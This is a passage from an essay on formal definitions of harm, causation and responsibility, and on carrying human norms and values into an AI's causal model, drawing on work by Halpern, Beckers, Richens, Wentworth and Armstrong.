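### Preempted harms and withheld benefits

In Bradley's example of preemption, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. On the counterfactual comparative account, the heart attack therefore did not harm him, which seems wrong. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, solve this without norms, using the definition of causation that handles the backup poisoner. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed the fact that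 the cannonball did not kill Batman, he lives.

It does have a drawback. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a case in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. So the officer's decision counts as harming a soldier who would have died either way.

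Richens and colleagues instead let the modeller choose which causal routes to include, and two of their examples show what can guide that choice. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob to spare him the torture. The causal models are equivalent, but Richens and colleagues think Alice harms Bob only in the robbery. They exclude the route through Eve's action in the robbery but include it in the shooting, because Alice fired to prevent the torture. The equations don't contain her reason, so the modeller has to supply it.

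The other problem is harder to solve by improving the definition of causation. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit him. Whether Robin has the clubs depends straightforwardly on Batman's decision, so there is no mistake about causation to fix.

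### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues deal with the golf clubs by adding a *default utility*, a level of welfare that an outcome must fall below to count as harm. Their model has an outcome variable, a utility u(o) for each outcome o, and a default d. Suppose someone does x and the outcome is o. Then x harms a person if there is an alternative act x′ and another outcome o′ such that:

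- u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default;
- doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′;
- u(o) < u(o′), so the other outcome would have been better for the person.

The second condition uses the same definition of causation as the Batman case, so it lets us hold other facts fixed when we switch x to x′.

If Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, the default is his welfare without them. He isn't below that default, so Batman does not harm him by not giving him the clubs. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season, Beckers and colleagues find it plausible to set the default at his welfare with the clubs. Under that default, Batman does harm him.

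Their example of a restaurant tip has the same structure. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, put numbers on it by supposing that the bill is $100 and that the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. Consider a customer who could leave $20 but leaves nothing:

| | Where people expect a 20% tip | Where people expect no tip |
|---|---|---|
| Waiter's actual utility | 0 | 0 |
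| Waiter's utility with a $20 tip | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Default utility | 0.2 | 0 |
| Is the waiter below the default? | Yes | No |
| Harm | 0.2 | 0 |

The amount of harm is the smaller of d and u(o′), minus u(o). Both columns have the same customer, money and equation, and differ only in the default, which comes from local custom. A customer who has only $5 and leaves all of it does no harm in either place, because she had no better alternative.

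Changing the default can also reverse a decision. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would raise this to 1 if it cured her, but she might die, which has a utility of 0. Let the chance of death be 0.1. If the default is full health, the medication does an expected harm of 0.45 and the surgery 0.05, so a program that minimised harm would recommend surgery. If the patient is used to living on the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery still does 0.05, so the program would recommend the medication. (The paper gives 0.5 and 0.1 for the first pair, apparently by measuring straight from the default, but the order is the same.)

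Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default. They expect reasonable people to disagree, for instance about whether a doctor who performs euthanasia harms a patient in great pain, and they consider it an advantage that their definition can represent such disagreements. Dalrymple and colleagues adopted a default-utility definition of harm in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with formal safety guarantees.

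The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the car had done nothing and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. The default utility is also 1. Swerving harms Bob because, if the car had not swerved and we hold fixed the fact that he did not hit the other car, he would have been unhurt. But it does not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would really have left him worse off. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him and let him steer. The manufacturer left that option out of the model because it assumes drivers need 10 seconds to react. If the model includes the option, and Bob is right that he would have done better by steering, the car strictly harmed him.

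### A default action

Richens and colleagues use a *default action* instead of a default utility. They ask how well off the same person would have been if the agent had taken the default action. The expected harm of an action is then the average of

max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken).

The expected benefit is the same expression with the utilities swapped. Because negative differences count as zero, gains to some people can't cancel losses to others.

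They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, but Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Their model assumes that a patient's reaction to treatment 2 is independent of whether she would have recovered untreated. With no treatment as the default action and survival as the only thing that matters, the results are:

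| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The harm of 0.1 comes from patients who would have recovered untreated but die from treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.2). Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. In both rows, benefit minus harm is 0.3, the improvement over no treatment, so a program that considered only recovery rates would rate the treatments equally. The program that Richens and colleagues propose maximises utility minus λ times harm, where λ is the weight it gives to harm, and any positive λ favours treatment 1.

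Changing the default action can also reverse a verdict. In their version of the golf example, Bob has clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him. If she has no obligation to do so, the default is that she keeps them, and the harm of keeping them is 0. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm of keeping them is 1.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so anyone trying to minimise harm would prefer no treatment to treatment 2. But the rule Richens and colleagues recommend also counts utility. Under that rule, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is better unless λ is above 3. When Richens and colleagues apply the rule to drug doses, however, they try λ values of 10 and 100, which would rank no treatment above treatment 2.

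Beckers and colleagues take recovery as the default utility and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die after receiving it but would have recovered with treatment 2, while treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Richens and colleagues reply that people would normally call treatment 1 less beneficial for those 16%, rather than harmful.

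### Which norms come back with the default?

Removing norms from the definition of "cause" seems only to move them into the choice of default. The tip and golf examples support this, because in both the verdict changes with a custom or an obligation while the causal model stays the same.

Richens and colleagues would accept this only in part. They describe the default as a baseline for comparison, like the placebo in a drug trial, not as what the agent ought to have done. No norm is needed to say that 10% of all patients would have lived untreated but die from treatment 2. But an instruction to avoid harm does not specify a baseline. Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever applies the definition, and in their own examples they often base it on people's duties.

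However, the norms that return may not be the ones that affected people's causal judgments. In the pen case, a default utility describes the receptionist's welfare, so it applies equally to everyone who takes a pen. Smith and the assistant both harm her if the default is that she has a pen, and neither does if the default is that she has none. No default utility matches the participants' judgment that only one of the two caused her problem.

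Default actions can give that answer because each agent has their own. Suppose Smith's default is to leave the pens alone, as the rule requires, and the assistant's is to take one, as assistants are allowed to and usually do. Taking a pen then does harm only when Smith does it. A designer who removed norms from the definition of "cause" but took default actions from the department's rules would still have copied the norm effect.

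However, default actions based on rules would copy the influence of only some norms. In the festival example, Mark's cigarette ignites a cloud of coloured powder. If the festival bans smoking, his default action is not to smoke, which would prevent the injuries. If the festival asks people to wear a green cap, his default is to smoke with the cap on, and the powder would still explode. These defaults would therefore preserve the effect of relevant norms and remove the effect of silly ones, roughly as most participants did when they compared the cases side by side.

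But if smoking is allowed and Mark's default is to smoke, he harms nobody, even though his cigarette injures several people. Beckers and colleagues make a similar objection about a doctor who prescribes a standard drug and unexpectedly triggers a severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants a comparison with no drug, whatever the guidelines required. That is reasonable, but it means a program has to work out which comparison people have in mind each time they use the word "harm".

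Default utilities have the opposite weakness, since they can't represent who owed what to whom. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has no obligation to Bob, decides not to give him her golf clubs. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than Bob's welfare after it. But then Alice's decision also counts as harm, because Bob would have been better off if she had given him the clubs. Similarly, if the default is high enough for the neighbour's failure to water the dead flowers to count as harm, the stranger's failure counts as harm too, even though only the neighbour had promised to water them.

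### Could inaction or the previous state be the default?

A defender of a norm-free definition of harm can reply that the default doesn't have to come from a norm. It could be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, or how well off the person was beforehand.

Inaction sometimes works well as the baseline for measuring harm. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment for Alice, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, however risk-averse it is, and instead changes the size of the investment or cancels it. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant does make the trade if its baseline is leaving the investment alone. This baseline is natural here because Alice made the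 investment herself and presumably wants to know what the assistant has added to her losses.

It is less natural for a doctor who withholds routine treatment. Richens and colleagues consider one whose guidelines require treatment 1 but who gives nothing, and the patient dies. They compare this doctor with a passing bystander who has no duty of care and also gives nothing. Suppose that both could have given treatment 1 and that nothing else was available. It would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated. The expected harm, given that the patient has died, is then:

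| Default | Doctor | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The patient's previous state (alive) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| What each of them had a duty to do | 0.6 | 0 |

The middle row uses the default-utility definition, and the other rows use default actions. Neither of them harms the patient if the default is inaction, but both do if it is the previous state. Only the last row, which uses the doctor's duty, distinguishes between them.

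Using the previous state as the default works better if the patient has been receiving the treatment for years, because stopping it would leave her worse off than before. It doesn't help with a patient who needs her first dose, and its meaning is unclear for someone whose health is already failing. Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, to save five patients with his organs. They take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one. But the five patients are alive now and will die without the organs, so leaving Billy alone meets the definition's conditions for harming all five. To avoid this, the default for the five has to include their approaching deaths. The default is then what would happen if the hospital did nothing, and that kind of default also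 clears the doctor who withholds treatment.

More recent definitions still compare an action with a baseline. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) sets out a definition that uses the existing standard of care as the baseline. If treatment 1 is the standard, giving no treatment harms 30% of patients, and treatment 2 harms 16% instead of 10%. This gives the expected verdict on the doctor, but a standard of care is itself a norm. Judging harm by an AI's internal model, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does, also requires a baseline decision.

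*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to avoiding norms. It studies programs that learn from rewards, and it compares pairs of available actions by their average results. A person is harmed if the action that is better on average leaves them worse off than the other would have. By this definition, Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients compared with no treatment. But the definition doesn't apply to a doctor who withholds treatment, because that is the worse action on average.

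Harm can be defined consistently without norms if one accepts that the doctor and the bystander are alike in terms of harm, and records separately that the doctor broke a duty. However, if inaction is the default, a medical program told only to avoid harm could withhold routine treatment without violating its instruction. The designer would have to decide what the program's duties were and add an instruction about them.

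### Blameworthiness and responsibility

Perhaps responsibility can do without a default, since what an agent believed may matter more than any baseline. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from how much more likely the agent thought the outcome was under the chosen act a than under an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)).

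The probabilities are those the agent assigns before acting. In the treatment example, a patient has a 0.5 chance of dying untreated and a 0.2 chance with treatment 1, so δ is 0.3 for anyone who knows this and withholds the treatment.

If Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but people don't usually blame Bob for doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also consider the burden that the act and its alternatives place on the agent, including effort, time, emotional upheaval and danger. Which burdens count depends partly on the modeller, and the amount of sacrifice we expect seems to depend on norms, since people expect more of a firefighter than of a passer-by. Yet these burdens can't fully replace duty. If the bystander is a visiting doctor with the same drug in her bag, who could give it as easily as the doctor on duty, both have the same δ and the same burdens,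 but only the doctor on duty was supposed to treat the patient.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) goes further in keeping norms out. On this definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent had control over the act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent met an epistemic condition. The condition is that the agent believed some alternative act would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

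The second possibility covers a member of a firing squad who knows that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. The likelihood of the outcome still takes priority over the likelihood of causing it. Beckers describes an assassin who turns on a switch, which raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 but lowers the chance that his choice causes it from 0.6 to 0.4. The assassin seems clearly responsible, even though he chose the option less likely to make him a cause.

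Beckers's causal condition does not mention norms either. Roughly, the act must be a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, and the alternative must not produce the outcome by the same route. He sets aside responsibility that comes from social expectations, such as a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on the ship. He also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which requires a judgment about whether the outcome was good or bad. These choices make his definition nearly free of norms, but they leave out some of what the receptionist wants to know when she asks who is responsible. Beckers suggests that an AI could try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes, using the definition of harm he developed with Chockler and Halpern. An AI that did this would again need a default.

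Even without duties, norms can affect responsibility through what agents expect of each other. Beckers imagines two assassins who both shoot, when either shot would have been enough. One is reliable and the other almost never shoots. Suppose each knows the other's habits, and their chances of shooting are 0.9 and 0.1. The reliable assassin thinks his shot raises the chance of death from 0.1 to 1, while the other thinks his raises it only from 0.9 to 1, so the one who acts typically is more responsible. If both shots are needed, the one who acts atypically is more responsible, because the reliable assassin thinks his shot raises the chance from 0 to only 0.1, while the other thinks his raises it from 0 to 0.9. People's causal ratings reverse in the same way, and Beckers derives the reversal from the agents' beliefs without putting normality into his definition of cause.

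For broken rules, the result depends on whether people expect others to obey. If the assistant in the pen case expects Professor Smith to follow the rule and thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that he will take a pen, then by her own estimate, taking one herself raises the chance of a shortage by only 0.1. If she expects him to do what professors in the department usually do, the figure might be 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent's beliefs are reasonable, but whether it is reasonable to rely on a colleague to obey a rule he often breaks is partly a normative question. The office program can't rely on Smith because it has correctly predicted that he will take the other pen. By its own estimate, taking one therefore raises the chance of a shortage from 0 to 1.

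## What must be carried over when human values are translated into an AI's own causal model?

So far the office program has used the same three variables as the people in the office: whether Smith takes a pen, whether the assistant takes one, and whether the receptionist runs out of pens. A more capable AI would probably model the office in far more detail. The receptionist's values would still be about pens, colleagues and missed messages, so a designer would have to map those concepts onto the AI's variables. That mapping might preserve everything the AI needs for prediction but lose whatever led her to call Smith the cause.

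The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by asking him to rank possible worlds from pictures. A genocide is taking place in one of these worlds, but he probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank that world about the same as one without a genocide, even though he would prefer the second. His values depend on what is actually happening, which he can only estimate from what he sees. Statisticians call such unobserved quantities latent variables. An AI with a better model of the world may have no variable that matches one in his, just as nothing in modern medicine matches the "night air" that people once blamed for malaria.

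The same thing can happen with the pens. A picture of an empty pen tray doesn't show who was allowed to take them, so a program that learned from rankings of such pictures would have no basis for connecting the receptionist's complaint with the rule.

### When a coarse model fits a finer one

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give a precise account of when a coarse causal model fits a finer one. They start with a function τ that translates each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one. Roughly, the coarse model is an *abstraction* of the fine one if, in all circumstances and for every intervention i that the modeller allows,

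τ(result of i in the fine model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

Here τ determines ω(i), the coarse counterpart of i. Intervening in the fine model and then translating the result leads to the same state as translating the intervention and then applying it in the coarse model.

Suppose the program records the minute when each person takes a pen, if they take one, and the number of pens left. The function τ turns any minute into "takes a pen" and zero pens left into "shortage". If the professor is stopped from taking a pen, one pen is left in the fine model, which τ translates as no shortage. In the coarse model, C becomes 0, and the equation E = C and A also gives no shortage.

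Some interventions on a fine-grained causal model have no counterpart in a coarser one. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the fine model contains 99 voters and the coarse model contains only the vote totals of three groups and the winner. Changing one person's vote doesn't determine the group's total, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes it as only a partial intervention on the coarse variable. The modeller therefore has to decide which interventions to allow, and Beckers and Halpern describe these as the ones "that we care about for some reason or other".

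Their stricter definition, *strong abstraction*, removes most of this freedom. It fails, for example, when the fine model contains an object's mass, height and velocity and the coarse model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies, but because it doesn't fix the value of either, τ maps it to no intervention at all. An ordinary abstraction is still possible if the modeller allows only interventions that set all three quantities together.

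Suppose the fine model has a variable for the department's rule. Professors in the story take pens anyway, so changing the rule would not change how many pens are left. The map can therefore drop the rule and satisfy even the strong definition. If the rule did influence people, the map might have to keep it, but only as one more influence on who takes pens, and nothing in the definition would mark Smith's act as a violation.

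### Two stories with one equation

In the pen case, the equation can't distinguish between the two people. Another pair of examples suggests that equations can't always settle whether something is a cause at all. In the first, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started a fire on its own. The second is from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), which adapts a case by Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but changes his mind and leaves it out of the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote that would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Ned Hall published another example of this problem in 2007.

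| | Fire | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | The arsonist drops a match | The bodyguard adds an antidote |
| A = 1 | Lightning strikes | The assassin leaves out the poison |
| E = 1 | The forest burns | The victim survives |
| Equation | E = C or A | E = C or A |
| Do people call C a cause of E? | Yes | Mostly no |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The two stories have the same equation, and every variable has the value 1 in both.
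2. Any definition of "cause" that uses only equations and values must therefore give the same verdict on the match and the antidote.
3. People give different verdicts.
4. So their verdicts depend on something besides the equations and values.
5. An abstraction guarantees only that states and the results of interventions match. It doesn't guarantee that this further thing survives the translation.

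The third step is less certain than it seems because Halpern and Hitchcock cite no experiment for their claim about what most people would say about the antidote. But few readers are likely to disagree with them.

Halpern and Hitchcock's remedy is the normality ranking. Their 2010 paper gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote in it, rank 1 to coffee with one of them, and rank 2 to coffee with both. The antidote counts as a cause only if the world that would reveal the dependence, with poison and no antidote, is at least as normal as the actual world, with antidote and no poison. They say it is less normal, but their ranking gives both worlds rank 1, so the antidote passes the test. Ranking poison as less normal than antidote seems reasonable and gives the intended verdict, but a program that received the ranking as printed would get the case wrong.

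### Would better variables be enough?

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, reject this use of norms. They argue that the antidote case only shows a bad choice of variables, and that a better model separates it from the fire without a ranking. The three-variable model leaves out how an antidote works, so a better one adds a variable N, which is 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison. In the story N is 0, because there was no poison to neutralise.

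Halpern and Pearl's definition now gives the expected verdict on its own. To make survival depend on the antidote, we have to imagine poison in the coffee. The definition allows this only if the victim, given the antidote, would still survive when we hold the intermediate steps at their actual values. With poison in the coffee and N held at its actual value of 0, he dies despite the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. The match passes the same test, because if we add a variable for whether it ignites the undergrowth, the variable's actual value is 1, and holding it there keeps the fire going.

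This repair isn't arbitrary, because Halpern and Hitchcock also add variables to explain why Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. They suggest that an extra variable affects the verdict only if it creates a new route through the model. The undergrowth lies on an existing route, but N creates a new one, because the poison now affects survival both directly and through N. By their standard, the original antidote model looks too small.

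An AI that modelled the chemistry of the coffee would very likely have a variable like N, but it could lose that variable when translating its model into people's coarser terms. If the coffee contains both substances, preventing the neutralisation kills the victim, and the three-variable model has no counterpart for that intervention. Strong abstraction therefore forbids dropping N, but the ordinary definition of abstraction permits it if the modeller decides that interventions on neutralisation don't matter. A designer could avoid the problem by applying the definition of "cause" directly in the fine-grained model.

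That raises the question of how detailed the model should be, since adding detail can change the verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock propose checking whether the verdict stops changing as one adds variables. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Causation, Production, and Dependence* instead develops a theory whose verdicts don't change when a modeller removes inessential variables. But choosing variables more carefully need not mean giving up defaults, and Gallow's *How to trace a causal process* (2022) still distinguishes default from deviant states.

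Adding variables to the model doesn't solve the problem in the pen case. However detailed it is, an accurate model of the office will imply that a pen would have been left if either person had not taken one, so both acts still count as causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition. A more detailed model might distinguish the acts in another way, such as by who reached the desk first, but Schwenkler and Sievers changed people's ratings of Smith by changing only the rule. Blanchard and Schaffer's reply weakens the antidote story as an argument for transferring norms, but anyone who accepts the reply still has to explain the pen ratings as an error or as a matter of what is useful to say.

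Some of these verdicts may not deserve to be transferred. In another of Hitchcock's stories, two bodyguards want to look like heroes. One puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the other adds poison only once the antidote is in. Most people, though far from all, deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Yet the story has the same structure as the one about the backup assassin, where people do call the first assassin's poisoning a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock see this as a reason to add norms. The philosopher Christopher Clarke argues in *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt* that no coherent theory can respect typical intuitions about both kinds of case, and he says his argument assumes nothing about the nature of causation. If he is right, a normality ranking can't reconcile those intuitions either, and a program that reproduced all of people's verdicts would be inconsistent.

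### What each view requires

On the bias view, a designer needs to transfer only the equations, with enough variables to handle cases like the antidote.

The normative concept view also requires a normality ranking, which is hard to transfer because how normal an event is depends on how finely it is described. Suppose that an assistant takes a pen on 90% of mornings, and is equally likely to do so at any of 60 minutes. In the receptionist's terms, taking a pen is more normal than leaving the pens alone. But in a model that records the minute, taking one at exactly 10:05 has a probability of 1.5%, while taking none has a probability of 10%. If the program ranked these fine-grained worlds by frequency, leaving the pens alone would be more normal than what the assistant did, so her act would count as a cause of the shortage, whereas it would not if the program used the receptionist's categories.

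To get the receptionist's answer, the program would have to add up the probabilities of the 60 versions before ranking anything, so it needs her categories as well as her norms. Applying a rule such as "Faculty members must buy their own pens" also depends on how the department classifies people and acts. The program has to identify which of its states count as taking a pen, including whether borrowing one to sign a form counts. Beckers and Halpern's definitions place no conditions on rankings, so a map can satisfy them without preserving which states are more normal than others.

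If causation holds relative to a background set of possibilities, as McDonald proposes, the program needs to know which possibilities people have in mind, and their norms are probably the best evidence of that.

On the pragmatic view, the designer transfers the equations and a model of what speakers know, what they want and what they expect a listener to infer. Norms belong in this model as facts about people. If the model of speakers is wrong, the program could make every prediction about pens correctly and still misunderstand the instruction to avoid causing harm.

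### What behaviour reveals about an AI's own view of harm

A designer who has transferred one of these packages might check the result by watching what the AI does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind work out how much an observer could learn this way. They assume that the AI chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts will work best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its current environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the internal model.

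Even under these generous assumptions, more than one internal model can fit the observations. In one example, two models match exactly on the results of two treatments in the patients seen so far, but differ on what would happen if a second drug fixed the patients' blood pressure. The treatments' success rates would then be 0.2 and 0.8 under one model and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the program's choice would depend on which model it had.

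Beliefs about harm are similarly hard to determine. Bellot and his co-authors measure harm against a default decision, much as Richens and colleagues did, and show that behaviour only sets limits on how much harm the AI believes a decision does. In Richens and colleagues' example, treatment 2 saves 80% of patients, while only half would recover untreated. If no treatment is the default, an AI might believe that the 20% who die would all have died anyway, which makes the expected harm 0, or that they would all have recovered untreated, which makes it 0.2. Both beliefs fit the same recovery rates. (These limits come from the definition of harm in Bellot's paper, because the inequality printed there doesn't match it.) Treatment 1 has the same recovery rate, so an observer gets the same range for it, although it does no harm in Richens and colleagues' model.

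The result is worse in the case of fairness, because behaviour gives no evidence of whether the AI believes a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

These results concern an AI that pursues a single measure of success. A program that also tried to avoid harm might reveal its beliefs by choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2. The office program's behavior could be harder to interpret. If it leaves the last pens alone, it may count its own act as a cause of the shortage, or it may have copied people's norms and simply be trying to make sure the receptionist gets her message. To find out which, the designer would have to inspect its internal model or test it in a case where the two explanations lead to different choices.

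## Can a learner tell from human judgments which norm effects are values and which are errors?

An AI can't always tell from people's judgments why they made them, just as a designer can't always tell from an AI's decisions what it believes about harm. The office program could collect thousands of ratings like those in the pen study and learn to predict the next one almost perfectly. The ratings still might not be enough to determine whether people single out Professor Smith because they care about broken rules or because they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind about learning preferences from behaviour.

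### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a *reward function* R and a *planner* p. R gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, so it includes all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. Her *policy* π is what she does in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if

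p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner can ignore the values and produce π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values at all. Three extreme ways of splitting a policy always fit:

- The person is fully rational. R gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she picks the action with the highest value.
- The person is fully anti-rational. R gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she picks the action with the lowest value.
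- The person values nothing, and the planner produces π anyway.

So Smith may take a pen because he wants one, or he may hate taking pens and always do what he hates. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, since the proof assumes that the learner already knows his whole policy. Acting cautiously wouldn't guarantee a low loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

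A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd splits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any split that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three extreme splits add very little to that program, so they are among the simplest available. A sensible split has to add details about bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that these details make it longer, and they support this with informal arguments.

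They do prove that reversing both the values and the planner gives a split of about the same length, if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

### Applying the result to the pen case

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss causal judgment, so applying their result to the pen case is an analogy and not something they proved. Ratings take the place of actions, and the concept of cause takes the place of values. The planner becomes whatever turns a person's view of who caused the shortage into a number from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 5.2 for Smith and 2.8 for the assistant, and at least three splits reproduce them exactly:

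| Split | Concept's value for Smith | Concept's value for the assistant | How people reach their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive concept plus blame | 4.0 | 4.0 | Add 1.2 for breaking the rule and subtract 1.2 for following it |
| Normative concept without error | 5.2 | 2.8 | Report the value as it is |
| Reversed concept | 2.8 | 5.2 | Subtract the value from 8 |

The ratings don't rule out the reversed split, though nobody would believe it. The other two splits are versions of the bias view and the normative concept view, and they have different implications for what the office program should do when it is about to take one of the last two pens. If it has been told to avoid causing harm, only the bias view's descriptive concept gives it a reason to leave the pen.

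Preferring the simpler split doesn't help much either, because both splits have to include the department's rule and the size of its influence, and moving that information from the concept to the bias hardly changes the total length.

The 4.0 in the table is also arbitrary. In Alicke's model, people exaggerate a wrongdoer's contribution, which might suggest a value of 2.8 for each person and a bias of 2.4 points for Smith. A learner that took the scale literally would then conclude that neither of them caused the shortage. So even a designer who is sure the norm effect is an error can't correct it just by subtracting a bias from the ratings. The fact that the shortage depended on both people has to come from the causal model.

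*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this kind of problem with one in physics. If two theories of gravity make exactly the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which is right. The splits in the table also predict the same ratings, but a program would behave differently depending on which split it acted on.

Psychological experiments can still rule out particular accounts of the bias. For instance, a simple tendency to add points for wrongdoing can't explain deflation. But a defender of such an account can usually repair it by adding another tendency, and the ratings don't determine when such additions become unreasonable.

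### Stating what counts as an error

A learner needs something besides behaviour to tell values from errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, call this a *normative assumption* and compare it to a label on a piece of training data. One of their examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a full list of these assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand.

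Their own experiment shows why the labels matter, though they designed it to study a different danger. They simulated a system that recommends videos to 150 users. Each video had five features related to what users like and five related to tricks that keep them watching, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user finished a video was

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R measures how far the video was from the user's preferences and Δ_p how far it was from the user's weaknesses. The formula treats the two alike, so nothing about who finished which video could reveal which features were the preferences. The difference lay in the users' welfare, which Gorman and Armstrong made depend only on Δ_R. A system that knew both sets of features and maximised viewing got users to finish about 77% of videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the videos users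 would like best managed only about 46%, and left them better off.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how many labels a learner would need. In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of bias are enough for an algorithm to interpret psychology papers and other writing about people, which then supply the remaining labels. In the pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, so the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it goes beyond the labelled examples.

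Norm effects look closer to the pessimistic scenario. Suppose a designer labels the effect of the green-cap rule as an error. The learner could conclude that all norm effects are errors, or that only the effects of rules unconnected with the outcome are, because the label is consistent with both. The psychology literature wouldn't settle which conclusion is right, because Alicke and his colleagues describe the influence of blame as a distortion, while Hitchcock and Knobe defend the influence of norms as useful.

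### Models with named biases

A designer can instead specify particular biases and let the learner estimate how strong they are. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone with this tendency may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

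In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person goes to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids passing the doughnuts. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is similar to the model's answer, but the margin of error includes 50%, so the result doesn't show that most people would agree.

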